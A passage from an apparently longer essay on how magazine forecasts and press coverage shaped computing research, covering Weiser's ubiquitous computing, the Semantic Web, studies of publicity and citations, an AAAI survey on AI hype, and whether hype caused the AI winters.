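Mark Weiser, who ran the computer science laboratory at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, published "The Computer for the 21st Century" in Scientific American in September 1991. He expected computers to spread through everyday surroundings until people stopped noticing them. His laboratory had already built some in three sizes, called tabs, pads and boards, which were roughly as big as a sticky note, a sheet of paper and a blackboard. Weiser thought this "ubiquitous computing" would gradually become the main way of using computers over the next twenty years.

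Phones and tablets overtook desktop and laptop computers as the most common way to browse the web in late 2016, within the 2005 to 2017 range that the 30% rule counts as correct. The forecast was therefore correct if phones count as ubiquitous computing. But Weiser wanted machines that would fade into the background, and people look at their phones constantly.

A research field grew up around the article. In *Yesterday's tomorrows*, Bell and Dourish (2006) found that almost a quarter of the papers at the field's main conference from 2001 to 2005 cited Weiser's founding articles, which they considered remarkable for a vision more than ten years old. They judged that 47% of the 108 papers from 2001 to 2004 were oriented towards a "proximate future", a world that is always about to arrive.

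Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist at Intel, and Paul Dourish, a computer scientist, thought that the vision of ubiquitous computing was distorting the research. Researchers who always wrote about the near future could ignore what people were already doing with computers and leave practical problems for someone else to deal with later. Bell and Dourish's counterexample was Singapore, where ubiquitous computing had arguably arrived while researchers elsewhere still wrote about it as something to come. By the end of 2004, about 92% of people there had a mobile phone, and residents called taxis by texting a code for their location. Drivers had paid road tolls automatically through a device in the car since 1998.

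Citations are imperfect evidence of influence. Bell and Dourish note that scientists cite well-known work partly to align themselves with an established tradition, so some of those authors may have chosen their projects first and cited Weiser afterwards. Weiser's article was also a progress report on work that had begun in the late 1980s, which his colleagues already knew about. Reeves (2012) agrees that such visions were instrumental in the field but names virtual reality as another of its key motivators. Weiser wanted to build computers into everyday surroundings and saw virtual reality as an attempt to put people inside the computer.

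Bell and Dourish also relied on the press's version of Moore's law, in which performance doubles every 18 months. They wrote that the law implied an 8,000-fold increase in performance over about twenty years. Moore's own doubling period of two years gives about a thousandfold increase. Moore told Scientific American that he had never said 18 months.

In May 2001 the same magazine published "The Semantic Web", by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, with James Hendler and Ora Lassila. It begins with a brother and sister, Pete and Lucy, whose mother needs physical therapy. Their software agents find well-rated clinics that are close to her home and covered by her insurance, then fit the appointments around everyone's schedule. For this to work, websites would have to label their information in a form that programs could interpret, using shared definitions called ontologies.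 An agent could then determine, for instance, that two sites used "address" in the same sense.

Engineers built most of the languages for this. In 1999 the web's standards body, which Berners-Lee directed, approved a language for describing data, so work had begun before the article appeared. It approved one for ontologies in 2004 and one for queries in 2008. Scientists use ontologies widely in medicine and biology. In 2011 the main search engines introduced a common vocabulary that millions of websites now use to label recipes, prices and events.

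The agents had not appeared by 2006, when Berners-Lee and two colleagues conceded that the idea "remains largely unrealized". A few months after the article came out, the writer Cory Doctorow had explained why: people who label their own pages are often lazy, sometimes lie, and disagree about categories. The search engines' vocabulary spread because website owners who used it could get more prominent results. Since 2025 several companies have sold AI agents that can fill in forms and make bookings, but these mostly read ordinary web pages written for people. A scorer could call the forecast of what agents would do for Pete and Lucy late, but the forecast of how they would do it looks wrong.

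Researchers and manufacturers, not journalists, wrote these five articles. They described work that they or their colleagues were doing, as did many of the scientists who wrote about AI for magazines between 1950 and 1975. Their influence may therefore have come from their positions as much as from the magazines. Berners-Lee could have promoted the Semantic Web through his standards body alone, but Engelbart, in a hut on Leyte, could have learned of Bush's ideas only from a magazine. The five cases also suffer from selection bias, since historians know about them only because something came of them.

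### Press coverage and citations

Citation counts can avoid this bias, since a researcher can compare papers that journalists covered with papers they ignored. But journalists try to pick important papers, which other scientists would have cited more anyway.

The sociologist David Phillips and three colleagues studied papers that the New England Journal of Medicine published in 1979 (UCSD, 1991). They compared those that The New York Times had covered with others of the same type in the same issue. The covered papers received 73% more citations in the first year after publication, and significantly more in each of the ten years the researchers checked.

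Phillips then used a strike that stopped the Times from selling newspapers between August and November 1978. Its journalists still chose medical papers to write about for a reduced edition, produced for the record, but the public could not read it. If the journalists were merely good at spotting important work, the papers they chose during the strike should also have received extra citations. They did not, and Phillips concluded that the publicity itself had increased citations.

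The strike test is clever but small. A weekly journal publishes about a dozen issues in three months, and the Times covered only a few papers in each. A few heavily cited papers can dominate an average, so a real difference in quality could easily have gone unnoticed. Journalists working on an edition that would not be sold may also have chosen papers less carefully. Because other news organisations followed the Times's lead, the 73% probably also includes the effect of their stories.

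Later studies found the same association, but without a strike to help explain it. In 2003 Vincent Kiernan looked at four leading journals and a wider range of newspapers and television news, and found that scientists more often cited papers that had received coverage. Daniele Fanelli reported in 2013 that newspaper coverage increased citations, more so in Britain than in Italy. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that newspapers had covered only 156 of 4,723 studies linking a risk factor to a disease, and that studies in more influential journals were much more likely to be covered. Papers in influential journals also attract more citations whether or not newspapers cover them, so studies that combine many journals have to allow for the journals' prestige. Phillips avoided this problem by using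 a single journal.

All of this evidence concerns medicine and other natural sciences, and none of it isolates the effect of magazines. The closest study of AI is about social media. In 2024 Iain Weissburg and colleagues examined more than 8,000 machine-learning papers, comparing those that two popular accounts on X had shared with similar papers the accounts had not shared. The median citation count was two to three times as high for the shared papers. The researchers matched the papers by year, conference and topic but could not match them by quality, and the people running the accounts were presumably trying to share the best ones.

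In an experiment published the same year, Trevor Branch and colleagues, who work mostly in ecology and conservation, promoted randomly chosen papers to their Twitter followers and found no detectable increase in citations three years later. A newspaper story may well have more effect than a tweet, and AI researchers may rely more on social media than ecologists do. Still, at least some of the large gap in the AI study is probably due to the choice of papers. Repeating Phillips's test for computing would require another interruption, such as a period when a magazine's editors chose papers to cover but could not publish the stories.

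### What AI researchers say about hype

Many AI researchers believe that exaggerated expectations affect their field. The best-known evidence comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. According to AIhub's *Report on the Future of AI Research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on 17 topics from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and 475 researchers answered an accompanying survey.

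In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks reports survey answers about hype. Only 36% of the respondents, or about 171 people, chose to answer these questions. Of these, 79% disagreed with the statement "The current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality of AI research and development", including 32% who disagreed strongly. When asked how the mismatch was hindering research, 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research, 12% said that theoretical research was suffering, and 4% said that fewer students were interested in academic work.

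Brooks warns that these respondents selected themselves, and people annoyed by hype are more likely to answer questions about it. The 74% amounts to about 127 people, or 27% of everyone who took the survey. The question "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?" was also leading, because it assumes that the mismatch is a hindrance. A researcher who thought hype had brought the field more money and students had no obvious way to say so. Brooks reads the answers as a complaint that people overestimate AI, but someone who thought the public underestimated it would also have disagreed with the first statement. The questions didn't mention the press, so the answers can't show how much journalists, companies or researchers are to blame.

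Hype reached the mainstream media decades ago, through the ENIAC headlines of 1946 and an article on Shakey in Life, a magazine that sold to millions of households. Brooks suggests, however, that it stayed within academic papers and scientific magazines until recently. His example of how hype affects other fields is more convincing. Social scientists have studied what new jobs displaced truck drivers could do, relying on forecasts about self-driving trucks that turned out to be far too optimistic. The research may still prove useful, since a company began driverless deliveries on one Texas route in spring 2025, but the researchers could have worked on something more urgent in the meantime.

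The survey also asked about remedies. Of those who answered, 78% wanted AI researchers to organise fact-checking of claims about AI, and 87% wanted an effort to educate the public, including journalists and investors. Fewer supported a repository of predictions that someone would check regularly, a kind of record that magazines have never kept of their own forecasts. The report gives total support for the repository as 59%, but its breakdown, in which 40% agreed and 29% agreed strongly, adds up to 69%.

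### Did the press cause the AI winters?

An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Brooks gives the usual explanation that hype exceeds reality, then enthusiasm collapses and funding disappears. But "hype" can mean promises that researchers make directly to funders as well as stories in newspapers and magazines. Funders who were disappointed when researchers didn't deliver what they had promised could have made cuts even if no journalist had written about AI.

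Press coverage probably helped raise money for machine translation. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated a few dozen carefully chosen Russian sentences into English. Newspapers and magazines reported it widely, and Léon Dostert of Georgetown suggested that machine translation might be a reality in important fields within three to five years. Government agencies then funded research for more than a decade. In 1966 a committee sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA reviewed the results and found that human translators were cheaper and more accurate, and that there was no shortage of them. American funding then all but ended.

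The Science Research Council, which funded AI in British universities, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973), the best-known British review, followed two months of reading and discussion. It described a "pronounced feeling of disappointment" among most researchers. It added that some publicised predictions had gone even further than most researchers expected, and had embarrassed the field when they failed.

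This is the clearest statement in a funder's review that public forecasts did harm, but it takes up one sentence of a long technical argument. Lighthill's general explanation for the failures was the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities that a program has to consider. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans, so a program that solves toy problems may be useless on real ones. He also compared AI unfavorably with conventional engineering, which had already produced an automatic landing system that flew more reliably than human pilots. The most extravagant forecasts he quoted, including machines more intelligent than people by 2000, came from letters that respected scientists had written to him rather than from magazines.

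Lighthill made some poor forecasts too. He said handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", but in the 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

An introduction published with Lighthill's report calls it an attempt at an "unbiased view" and says that British academics lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. But the historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. If so, the disappointments Lighthill listed served partly to justify a decision the council already favoured.

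Haigh also doubts that there was a general winter in the 1970s. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out and 3,500 by the middle of 1978, and it grew much faster than the association as a whole. In 1973 Congress passed a law that stopped the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, from funding work without a direct military purpose. The law applied to far more than AI, and Congress passed it because it was worried about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War. Membership figures don't measure funding, and Haigh accepts that the few laboratories with large DARPA contracts may have suffered. Researchers at those laboratories later wrote many of the memoirs, which may be why people remember the decade as a winter.

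In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh blames hype for the slump of the late 1980s. The boom had depended on expert systems, programs that applied hundreds of rules taken from human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading promoter of these systems, persuaded Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing unless the US government invested heavily. In 1983 DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme, which it sold to Congress by promising military applications such as self-driving vehicles. This case closely fits Van Lente's account of promises. The programme's managers had money because of what they had promised, and at the end of 1987 they abandoned the vehicle because it could not meet those promises, though general budget cuts also contributed.

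Companies had their own reasons to stop buying expert systems, which were supposed to replace scarce specialists but needed people to keep their rules up to date. Digital Equipment Corporation, whose system for configuring computers was the most famous success, had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems in 1989. The company said that this system and a related one saved more than $40 million a year, so it could afford the staff, but few other companies could. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which also began with bold and disputed claims in the 1970s but became standard because ordinary companies could use them. Their early promoters are now remembered as visionaries.

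Some of those involved discussed the role of the press before the slump began, so hindsight did not affect their views. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel from August 1984. Drew McDermott of Yale described an "AI Winter" in which vehicles failed to roll, every start-up collapsed and nobody could get money for anything related to AI. He did not think this very likely. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for Science, said people at the conference broadly agreed that coverage of AI was "abysmal". He thought the main trouble was that reporters and researchers disagreed about which issues mattered.

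Roger Schank, another Yale researcher, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He said it made no difference what the public read in Time and Newsweek. He worried about large companies setting up AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. When those groups produced little, he said, the companies' presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials, and funding would suffer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA disagreed. He found the people running the government's programmes level-headed and expected their funding to continue and probably grow.

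Ohlander's forecast failed within a few years. Schank was right that companies would be disappointed, though it is harder to show that their presidents' complaints reached the Pentagon and changed its budget. He may have dismissed the press too quickly, because executives read magazines, and articles about expert systems regularly featured the one that Digital Equipment used. A manager who had read only about that success might have expected the same results from an inexperienced team.

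Reporters seem to have lost interest in AI at the same time as funders or after them, which does not suggest that journalists started the collapse. The New York Times's coverage of AI began to decline only after 1987, the year DARPA gave up on its vehicle. To show that the press caused the cuts, a historian would need minutes or letters in which officials gave exaggerated coverage as a reason for withdrawing money. Lighthill's sentence about publicised predictions comes closest to such evidence. South Korea would make a useful comparison, because Haigh notes that AI funding and publications rose steadily there in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A study of forecasts in Korean magazines might show whether readers there had expected less or researchers had delivered more.
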